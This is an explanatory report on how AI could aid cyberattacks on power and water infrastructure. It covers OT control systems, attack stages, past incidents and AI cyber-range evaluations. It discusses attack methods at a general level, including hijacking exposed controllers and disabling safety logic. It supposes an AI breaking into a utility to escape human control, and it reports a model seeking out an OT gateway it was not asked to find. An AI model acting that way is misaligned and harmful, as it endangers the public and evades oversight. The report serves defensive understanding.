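# AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: redundancy, encryption and the discovery of software flaws

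## How is critical infrastructure controlled, and where could AI help an attacker?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a society. Computers control most of it, and a cyberattack on infrastructure is an attempt to do harm through those computers. The harm can range from stolen customer records to a city without electricity. States and criminals have targeted these systems for years, and AI can now do much of the software work they need. Whether that could lead to large and lasting damage depends a good deal on factors unrelated to AI: how pumps and circuit breakers get their commands, what operators can do when equipment fails, which messages a controller accepts, and how long software flaws stay open.

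### Pumps, breakers and the computers behind them

In a water treatment plant, for example, a sensor in the storage tank measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates equipment, compares the reading with a target that an engineer has set and starts or stops a pump. The sensor, controller and pump form a control loop. The plant has many such loops, including ones for the chlorine dose and the pressure in the mains, and they run automatically. Operators in a control room watch levels, flows and alarms on screens, and can change a target or switch a pump on or off from there.

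An electricity utility works in much the same way, but its equipment is spread over a region. Its substations hold breakers, which are large switches that connect and disconnect lines, and protective relays, which open a breaker automatically when a fault occurs. A control centre collects readings from the substations, every few seconds in some systems, and sends commands back by fibre, radio or telephone line. Everything from the tank sensor to the control centre is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Office IT, by contrast, handles email, billing and payroll.

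The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how much OT differs from office computing. Office computers last three to five years, while OT often lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Staff can restart an office server at short notice, but a plant has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and test every software change first. Many older controllers lack encryption or password protection, and may not have enough memory to add them. The priorities differ too. Operators at the water plant are much more worried that an outsider could stop the pump, or make the screen show a full tank when the tank is empty, than that an outsider could learn the tank level.

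OT used to be isolated, with its own wiring and specialised hardware. NIST describes how standard computers and network equipment have replaced much of that, because companies wanted production data in the office and remote access for maintenance. So a typical utility's plant network is now connected to its office network. Engineers call the division between the two segmentation. Good segmentation uses firewalls, a buffer network through which the two sides exchange data without direct contact, and separate accounts, so that a stolen office password doesn't work in the control room. Some sites also install a device that lets readings out of the plant but lets no data in.

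Infrastructure operators vary widely in how well they protect their systems. According to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US grid has more than 7,300 power plants and thousands of utilities, with very different budgets and security standards. A large electricity utility may have staff watching its networks around the clock, while a town's water plant may have one person who looks after the computers along with everything else.

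### Flaws, fixes and keys

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Programming errors and unchanged factory passwords can both be vulnerabilities. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install.

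The other terms come from cryptography. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that data came from the holder of a private key and that nobody has altered it since. For the water plant, authentication and signatures matter more than secrecy. A PLC that checks signatures rejects a control program the plant's engineers did not sign.

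### The stages of an attack

An attacker who wants to cut off the electricity utility's customers usually gets in through the office network, using a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unpatched server that faces the internet. The attacker then moves around inside, collecting more passwords and finding out which machines matter. Both stages call mainly for software skill, and the second also takes time, because moving too fast sets off alarms. Assante and Lee (2015) point out in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that ordinary business networks hold much information about the industrial process and its engineering, which an intruder can study without going near the OT.

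To reach the OT, an attacker usually has to cross the boundary, perhaps through an account that works on both sides or a supplier's maintenance link. But some operators have connected controllers directly to the internet, leaving no boundary to cross. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were searching for exposed PLCs and preparing AI-written tools to use against them (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

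The work up to this point resembles any other break-in, but learning the physical process takes engineering knowledge. The attacker has to work out which breaker feeds which district, what the relays will do automatically, what the operators will see and how fast they will react. This knowledge is specific to each site, because two water plants can use the same model of PLC for quite different jobs. Assante and Lee place this work in a separate second half of the attack, in which the attacker builds a capability for one particular installation and tests it on similar or identical equipment. An attacker who wants a serious physical effect may have to buy that equipment. Assante and Lee expect a long lag between the break-in and the attack proper, and most of the preparation happens out of the defender's sight.

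An attack can be fairly easy or extremely hard, depending on the effect the attacker wants. Assante and Lee rate disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, and easier than being able to attack again afterwards. Blanking the water plant's screens is a nuisance that operators can work around for a while. Damaging its pumps predictably, while keeping the alarms quiet and the safety equipment out of action, is much harder. Many hazardous sites also have safety systems that bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, and designers have traditionally kept these separate from the ordinary controls.

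However, industrial equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack disrupts it (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). An attacker may therefore cause a small outage with hardly any engineering knowledge, or even without intending to.

The attacker's last task is to keep the outage going. Once the power is out, crews drive to the substations and close breakers by hand while engineers disconnect the network, so the attacker may lose access within hours that took months to gain. To make an outage last for weeks, the attacker must either cause damage that crews cannot quickly repair or get back in, against defenders who now know they are under attack. This takes people and time, at many sites at once if the target is a region. Attackers can put in some of that time beforehand by pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access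 and keeping it for later use. CSIS reports strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have done this in US energy systems, so far without causing outages.

### Three different things people mean by an AI attack

"AI cyberattack" can mean an AI that assists a skilled team, one that makes a weak attacker more capable, or one that acts without direction. Each would face difficulties at a different stage of an attack.

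State hacking groups are the obvious skilled teams. Chris Meserole, who heads an association of AI developers, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), mostly concerns the software stages. Such teams can already hire engineers and buy test equipment, so AI adds speed and lets them handle more targets at once. But Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that a campaign remains slow if any part of it does. A team that writes exploits in an hour gains little if it then spends half a year testing on real relays. Still, Lohn thinks that a cut from months to weeks would matter, because defenders would get less warning and an attack could be ready in time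 for a sudden war.

Engineering knowledge is another important thing that weak attackers lack. OT was unfamiliar enough to deter many hackers, but security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that AI is removing this barrier while also helping defenders. In at least one real case, at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, yet the AI model identified the gateway towards the control systems without being asked to look for it, according to *AI in the Breach* (2026) by the industrial security company Dragos. The attempt to get through failed. Meserole expects small water and energy operators, which were once hardly worth a skilled attacker's effort, to become more attractive targets as automation gets cheaper. That sounds right, and it suggests there will be more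 attacks on poorly defended sites, with fairly simple effects. An AI can explain how a chlorine pump works and which alarms usually go with it, but it is much less clear whether it can replace testing on a copy of the real plant.

An AI acts without direction when no person chose the target or wanted the damage. It might break into a utility as a step towards some other goal, or to escape human control. People often confuse this with carrying out orders independently. In April 2025 Lohn described AI as often too unreliable for full autonomy, but in June 2026 Meserole told Congress that frontier agents perform complex cybersecurity tasks autonomously, including finding new vulnerabilities. If a criminal tells such an agent to break into an electricity utility and it works alone for three days, the criminal has still directed the attack.

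The difference matters because states worry about retaliation and criminals about arrest, while an undirected AI might respond to neither. It would also have to pay or persuade people to buy a relay or visit a substation. On an isolated network, a capable agent could choose its own actions without contacting a human controller, which Lohn counts as a possible advantage for attackers. But it would have to run on the victim's computers or exchange data with machines outside, and either can reveal an intruder.

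### How the three defences fit together

Redundancy is spare capacity, duplicate equipment or alternative ways of working that keep a service going when a part fails. Redundancy, cryptography and patching together make up the defence, but they act at different points. Lohn lists two familiar claims about cyber conflict that seem to contradict each other, that attackers must penetrate all the defences and that they need only one success. Both are true because an attacker must get past every defence on the route taken, but can choose among routes and try again.

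For any one route, the chance of lasting damage is a product:

P(damage) = P(entry) × P(reaching OT, given entry) × P(working attack, given OT access) × P(lasting effect, given a working attack)

Suppose an attacker has two routes into the water plant, with invented numbers for each. The server route starts at an unpatched office server and has to cross the boundary into the OT, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. The login route uses a supplier's stolen password for remote maintenance. The password is harder to get but leads straight into the OT, so the risk is 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001. The plant's total risk from one serious attempt is then at most 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003.

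| Change at the plant | Server route | Login route | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Patch the server | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Require a cryptographic key as well as the password for remote login | 0.002 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Halve the chance of lasting effect with spare pumps and manual operation | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

A strong defence at any step can stop an attack, but only on routes that include that step. Patching removes the server route but not the login route, because logging in with a valid password doesn't exploit a software flaw. The cryptographic key blocks the login route but doesn't protect the server. Redundancy doesn't prevent break-ins, but it limits the effect of both routes, because any attack that cuts off the water has to go through the same pumps.

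AI changes this calculation in two ways. If it supplies engineering knowledge that raises the chance of a working attack from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance of success triples to 0.009. If it also reduces the work per attempt enough for an attacker to try a hundred similar plants, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, compared with about 26% at the old odds, provided the attempts are independent. They would not be entirely independent, because defenders who catch one attempt can warn the other plants.

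A successful attack on one plant in a hundred would disrupt one town. Wider damage requires several attacks to succeed at the same time, which is much less likely if the plants fail independently. At the original odds of 0.003 per plant, the chance of bringing down two particular plants together would then be 0.003 × 0.003, or nine in a million. If both plants run the same controller with the same unpatched flaw, the chance could rise back towards 0.003. Likewise, within a single plant, a spare pump may fail along with the main one if both run on the same PLC. Designers usually build a lot of redundancy into the control systems of water and power networks, but NIST cautions that it may not be enough against a malicious attack.

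## What damage have cyberattacks on infrastructure done so far?

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers lasted between one and six hours. Other attacks have stopped a fuel pipeline, a petrochemical plant, a small power station and some town water pumps, for days at most. Another attack ruined equipment at Polish wind and solar farms without cutting off anyone's electricity. The damage so far has been mild, although several of these attackers seem to have wanted to do more.

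### Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, 2015 to 2017

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had begun breaking in much earlier, with deceptive emails and infected Word files. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes how the malware, BlackEnergy, then spread to control systems that the companies had connected to the internet. During the attack, the attackers operated the control screens remotely, disabled computers and jammed a telephone line that customers used to report outages. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the computers took much longer to recover, and the distributors ran their networks with impaired controls for weeks.

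A year later, hackers cut off a high-voltage substation outside Kyiv, leaving about a fifth of the capital's electricity demand unmet for roughly an hour. This time a program sent the commands to the breakers automatically. The US government attributes both attacks to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The attackers who caused the Kyiv outage may have failed to do the damage they intended. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the program also tried to disable protective relays. Engineers hurrying to restore power would then have reconnected lines without protection, which could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. The attempt to disable the relays failed because the attackers had made mistakes.

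The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant had a more dangerous target, the plant's safety system. Intruders installed a program there, since named Triton, that could have let them switch off the system's protection. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down, as designed, twice in a few months. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found the program after the second shutdown. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and alleged that the program's design would have allowed physical damage with catastrophic effects. The shutdowns interrupted production, and the intruders lost access that had taken them years to build.

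### Colonial Pipeline and the Polish wind farms

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 affected far more people than any of these, although the attackers never tampered with a pump or valve. A criminal group called DarkSide locked the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days to contain the attack, which affected about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel supply. CSIS describes price spikes, filling stations without fuel and a federal emergency response. DarkSide seemed surprised by the attention, and announced that it wanted money and did not want to cause problems for society. The ransom was about $4.5 million, and the indirect costs were between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. An attack that stays in the office network can therefore still stop a physical service if the operator no longer trusts its systems or cannot do business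 without them.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was purely destructive. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, during cold, snowy weather. At the wind and solar farms, they corrupted the software of devices that connect the sites to the grid operator, damaging some of the devices beyond repair. The farms kept generating power, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them remotely. At the heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase the computers, and the heat supply continued.

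Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian state hackers but disagree about which ones. CERT Polska pointed to a group that Western governments connect with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while Dragos and the security company ESET pointed to the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. The Polish case is also the first in this history with any hint of AI, because CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped to write the erasing program used at the manufacturing company. Even if it had, erasing files is simple, and the damage at the wind farms didn't depend on that program.

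### Water systems in a dozen states

Hackers had broken into American infrastructure before the water attacks of July 2026. From November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into at least 75 industrial devices in the United States. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the hackers put anti-Israel messages on the screens. By 2026, with Iran at war with the United States and Israel, the attacks had become more serious. FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes disruption since at least March in water, energy and local government. In some cases the intruders altered the controllers' programs so that alarms and automatic shutdowns no longer worked, and equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing.

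Between 26 and 28 July, pumps and controllers began to fail in dozens of towns. The attackers used a crude method that, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), involved reaching the controllers over the open internet and changing their passwords and network addresses, which locked out the staff. Utilities reported some flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. The agencies also noted that several victims had similar network set-ups, supplied by outside contractors, so a method that worked at one site could work at many.

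In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control and restored the water flow in a couple of hours. Residents never ran out of water because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them and ran the sites by hand. The worst case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where the attackers shut down a pump station, pressure dropped and officials told residents to boil their water.

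The published counts differ because they measure different things. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a CSIS tally of 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated the Georgia attack medium in severity and every other one lower. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted during July, and reports placed them in at least 12 states. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, the agency knew of no significant disruption. That understates what staff went through, since CISA's first bulletin, on 30 July, had mentioned boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations" (CISA, 2026). Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another time when so many targets had been hit at once with an effect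 on operations.

Iran is the likely attacker, though the public evidence is incomplete. US intelligence agencies reached that view within days, but officials cautioned that it was preliminary and that someone might be posing as Iranian, though former intelligence officials thought this unlikely (Volz and Londoño (2026), in *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*). President Trump blamed Minnesota's state government instead. McLaughlin reported in mid-August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed responsibility, but Nikita Shah wrote in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that it had. The group tends to exaggerate its successes, so a claim would be weak evidence. Investigators at a security company provided better evidence on 30 November, when they traced a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United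 States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers (Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026)).

Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the July outages. The FBI and EPA do not mention AI, and changing the password on an unprotected device hardly requires it. The AI-written tools that US agencies warned of in August were for Siemens controllers, while the FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers affected in July. Experts interviewed in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) think AI is making such attacks easier in general, but that doesn't show how anyone got into Braham's pump.

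### A British power plant

Much less is public about the British plant that went offline for four days in the same month. The Telegraph first reported the outage in August, citing unnamed sources who suspected Iranian hackers. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, then confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", without naming it. The incident had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply (Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*).

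The government has not explained how the attackers got in, what they did or how the plant restarted, so it is unknown whether AI played any role. One analyst told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. Four days is long compared with Braham's couple of hours, but the delay could mean either that equipment was damaged or just that a cautious owner wanted every computer checked before restarting. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days might even be a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

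### Volt Typhoon, an intrusion without an attack

A Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has broken into American power, water, transport and communications companies but has done nothing visible with its access. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. It mostly uses stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the computers, so its activity is hard to distinguish from the staff's.

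A town's water utility has few secrets that would interest Chinese spies, so US officials concluded that the group is pre-positioning, or gaining access in advance so that China could disrupt American infrastructure early in a conflict, for instance over Taiwan. The choice of targets is consistent with this aim. In late 2022 Microsoft detected a break-in at a water system on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases, and American intelligence agencies later attributed it to China (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026)). China denies involvement. CSIS reports that some experts doubt whether defenders will ever fully remove the group from US systems.

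Volt Typhoon has completed the break-in stage of an attack and may have moved towards the OT at some sites. There is no public information on whether it has also built and tested working attacks on particular plants, and the defenders may not know either. Stolen access can disappear when a utility replaces a server or changes its passwords, so a group that wants to remain able to attack has to keep returning to renew its access.

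| Case | Service lost | Duration | Attacker | How service returned | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Russia (GRU) | Crews closed breakers by hand | No |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's power demand | About 1 hour | Russia (GRU) | Manual switching | No |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Production at one plant | Two emergency shutdowns | Russian state institute, according to US prosecutors | Staff restarted the plant | No |
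| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | About 45% of East Coast fuel supply affected | 5 days | DarkSide, a criminal group | Company restarted the pipeline | No sign of it |
| Poland, December 2025 | None, but equipment ruined | No outage | Russian state hackers, agency disputed | Not needed | Suspected in one program |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Pressure or remote control in dozens of towns | Hours in Braham, longer manual running elsewhere | Probably Iran | Manual operation and backups | Unknown |
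| British power plant, July 2026 | One small plant, no effect on supply | 4 days | Iran suspected | Not public | Unknown |
| Volt Typhoon | None | Access for 5 years or more at some victims | China, according to the US | Not needed | No sign of it |

### Does a mild record mean a mild future?

States have attacked power grids for more than ten years, and power has come back the same day. But the outages were short for more than one reason, and attackers may have been able to do more damage than they did, so this table doesn't prove that infrastructure is tougher than the warnings suggest.

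Manual operation clearly helped limit the damage. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers attribute Ukraine's resilience partly to operators' skill at running the grid by hand when they couldn't see all of it on their screens, as well as to familiarity with Russian methods and help from abroad. The FBI and EPA found that the harm at American water utilities depended in part on whether staff could switch to manual control. Shah credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding, although the FBI had received reports of flooding. In all these cases the pumps and breakers still worked once somebody reached them, and manual operation would not have helped much if the attackers had burnt out the pumps.

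The attackers' motives also limited the damage. DarkSide wanted a ransom, and a national fuel shortage was likely to bring more police attention than money. If China caused a blackout in peacetime, it would reveal the access it has spent years gaining. In January 2026, according to CSIS, US Cyber Command reportedly turned the power in Venezuela off and on again to support the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. When an attacker wants an outage to end, its length is weak evidence of how long the attacker could have sustained it.

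Iran's motives are less clear. Small Wars Journal sets out two interpretations of the July attacks: Iran was holding back while sending a warning, or it was close to the limit of its ability. Shah thinks the hackers wanted to frighten people and took whatever poorly defended devices they could find, because tailored attacks take years. There is some evidence that they could have done worse, since Iranian hackers had disabled alarms and shutdowns at some American sites earlier in the year. However, hackers have to study each site to rewrite its safety logic, but not to change its passwords. They may therefore have been able to do serious harm at a few sites, but only minor harm at many.

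Restraint can't be the only reason the damage has been limited, though. If Slowik is right, the Russian hackers in Kyiv were trying to destroy equipment. The hackers in Saudi Arabia were tampering with the last protection against an explosion or a toxic release, and the attackers in Poland targeted heating in midwinter. None of them caused a lasting loss of service.

The war in Ukraine since 2022 is the strongest evidence that restraint alone doesn't explain why cyberattacks have done so little damage. Russia was openly trying to destroy the grid, and its hackers had been practising on it for years. Yet the Congressional Research Service judges the strategic effects of cyberattacks to have been comparatively limited, while missiles and drones brought the grid to the brink of collapse. The average Ukrainian household was without electricity for a total of five weeks between 10 October and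 the end of December 2022, far longer than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused.

Even this is not conclusive. Ukraine had prepared for years, with foreign help, and a country with plenty of missiles has less reason to spend months perfecting a cyberattack that may fail. CSIS points out that Iran has no long-range weapons that could damage energy infrastructure inside the United States, so a cyberattack could be worthwhile for such an enemy even if it were less effective than a missile. Cyberattacks can also destroy machinery, not just trip breakers. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked around a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. The attack took detailed knowledge of the site and a great deal of preparation, and Iran replaced the machines.

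The sample is also small. None of the seven attacks in the table that went beyond gaining access did large and lasting damage. If each had the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability of seeing none in seven would be (1 − p)⁷, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 35 percent. The seven outcomes therefore can't rule out even a fairly high chance of disaster per serious attempt. The true chance is probably far lower, given other evidence such as the engineering difficulties. Counting the 55 American water attacks separately would make the record look misleadingly reassuring, because they were one campaign using one simple method.

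The conditions behind those seven outcomes are changing as well. According to Unit 42, CyberAv3ngers went from defacing screens in 2023 to manipulating safety controls. By December 2026, Iran-linked hackers were again targeting water and energy utilities, with capabilities that researchers described as expanded (Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*). Nearly all the older cases come from a time when only a government had the resources for the engineering work, and most governments had reasons to stop short of a catastrophe. If AI makes that work easy enough for a group with no such reasons, the past restraint of Russia, China and Iran will be a poor guide to what the group does.

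## What can AI systems now do against industrial networks?

In simulations, the best AI models can now get from an office network to industrial controls without human help, although in the latest published results for such a network they failed more often than they succeeded. In one contractor's laboratory they also moved real equipment. There is much less evidence from actual attacks on infrastructure, mainly a failed attempt at a Mexican water utility and some AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. This is partly because test networks are easier targets than well-run plants. It may also be partly because the most capable models are only a few months old.

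### Two simulated networks

The most detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attack skills. A model starts with access to part of the network and has to complete a chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", has only 7 steps but includes an industrial control system as well as ordinary IT.

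*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. Opus 4.6 reached about 16 steps with a budget ten times larger, which required more money but no extra skill from the operator. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

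In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to finish the corporate range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It did not finish the industrial range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the IT sections of that range, so its failure reveals little about how it would have handled the industrial part. The low averages from earlier in the year may have the same weakness, since a model that stops at the second step of a chain is never tested on the later ones.

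By May, AISI had a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10. So the simulated controllers did not always stop a model that could get through the IT sections reliably enough.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which shows that it can succeed, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent.

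The evidence on the speed of improvement is better. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks, so these tests can no longer measure them properly.

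### How the ranges differ from a real utility

These two ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model starts inside the network, so the ranges don't measure how hard it is to break in. The designers also deliberately left a route to the goal. Cooling Tower's controllers aren't connected to real machinery, so an attack doesn't have to allow for a worn valve or an operator who notices that a pump sounds wrong.

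The missing alarms matter most when an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). On a range, every attempt starts from a clean network. At a large electricity utility, a noisy first failure could alert the staff, who would change passwords and disconnect machines before the next attempt. At a town's water plant where nobody monitors the network, an attacker could keep trying, much as on a range.

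Some other tests do include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a collection of test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that models could complete a fair share of realistic tasks and sometimes got past the protection on individual machines, but were far from reliable over a whole attack. Their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps after the break-in, and they left warning signs that defenders could have used.

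*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, also argues for tests with active defenders. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same system. A utility that does not fully clean up after an intrusion could therefore make the next one cheaper for the attacker.

AISI responded to criticism that its ranges were too easy by building a harder one, called Zero Energy. Despite the name, it imitates a research company and has no industrial equipment. It has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route to the goal. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken control in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that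 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes its one incomplete run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, which almost any criminal could afford. But 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed, and Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to incidents. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

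Zero Energy has no industrial part, so it doesn't directly update the Cooling Tower figures. But it suggests that the ordinary IT surrounding the controllers, where Mythos Preview got stuck in April, is now a much weaker barrier against the best models. Utilities have relied on that barrier because many of the controllers behind it can't verify who is sending them commands.

Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", when it unveiled the model in September. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

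### From the network to the machinery

The best public evidence on real equipment comes from Booz Allen, a US government contractor that tested frontier models in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment.

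Sixteen minutes is far shorter than the 15 hours that Zero Energy took, probably because the laboratory had a much weaker boundary or a shorter route. Real utilities vary just as widely. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and chose its own scenarios, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact time. Even so, the result suggests that unfamiliarity with industrial systems will not be enough to stop an AI.

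An attacker who can move equipment still needs knowledge of the particular plant to wreck it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most never reached the machinery. Among those that did, the outcome depended on whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. One intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

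If most intruders lack that understanding, an AI's ability to explain a plant could matter more than its speed at getting in. Frenos, a company that sells industrial security, tested something close to this in October 2026. It gave 10 models information about potential targets and asked them to put together the steps of an attack. The study had nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete plan. Sabin reports these success rates for complete plans:

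| Models in the Frenos study | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models' results varied widely, and their ranking was odd. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, did better than three that Frenos classed as frontier models. The frontier models may have refused some tasks, or the models may have coped differently with the simple software that Frenos used to guide them. Frenos did not disclose which models it tested, so outsiders can't check these explanations.

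It also tested plans rather than attacks. A plan that looks complete can still fail at the first controller whose settings differ from the manual. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, though its co-founder Harry Thomas may well be right that better software to guide the AI systems would have raised their scores.

AI can also help human hackers through conversation. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a report in which Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies for PLCs that water utilities use. In the near future, the more realistic attacker is probably a person who knows something about water plants and uses a model to supply the knowledge they lack.

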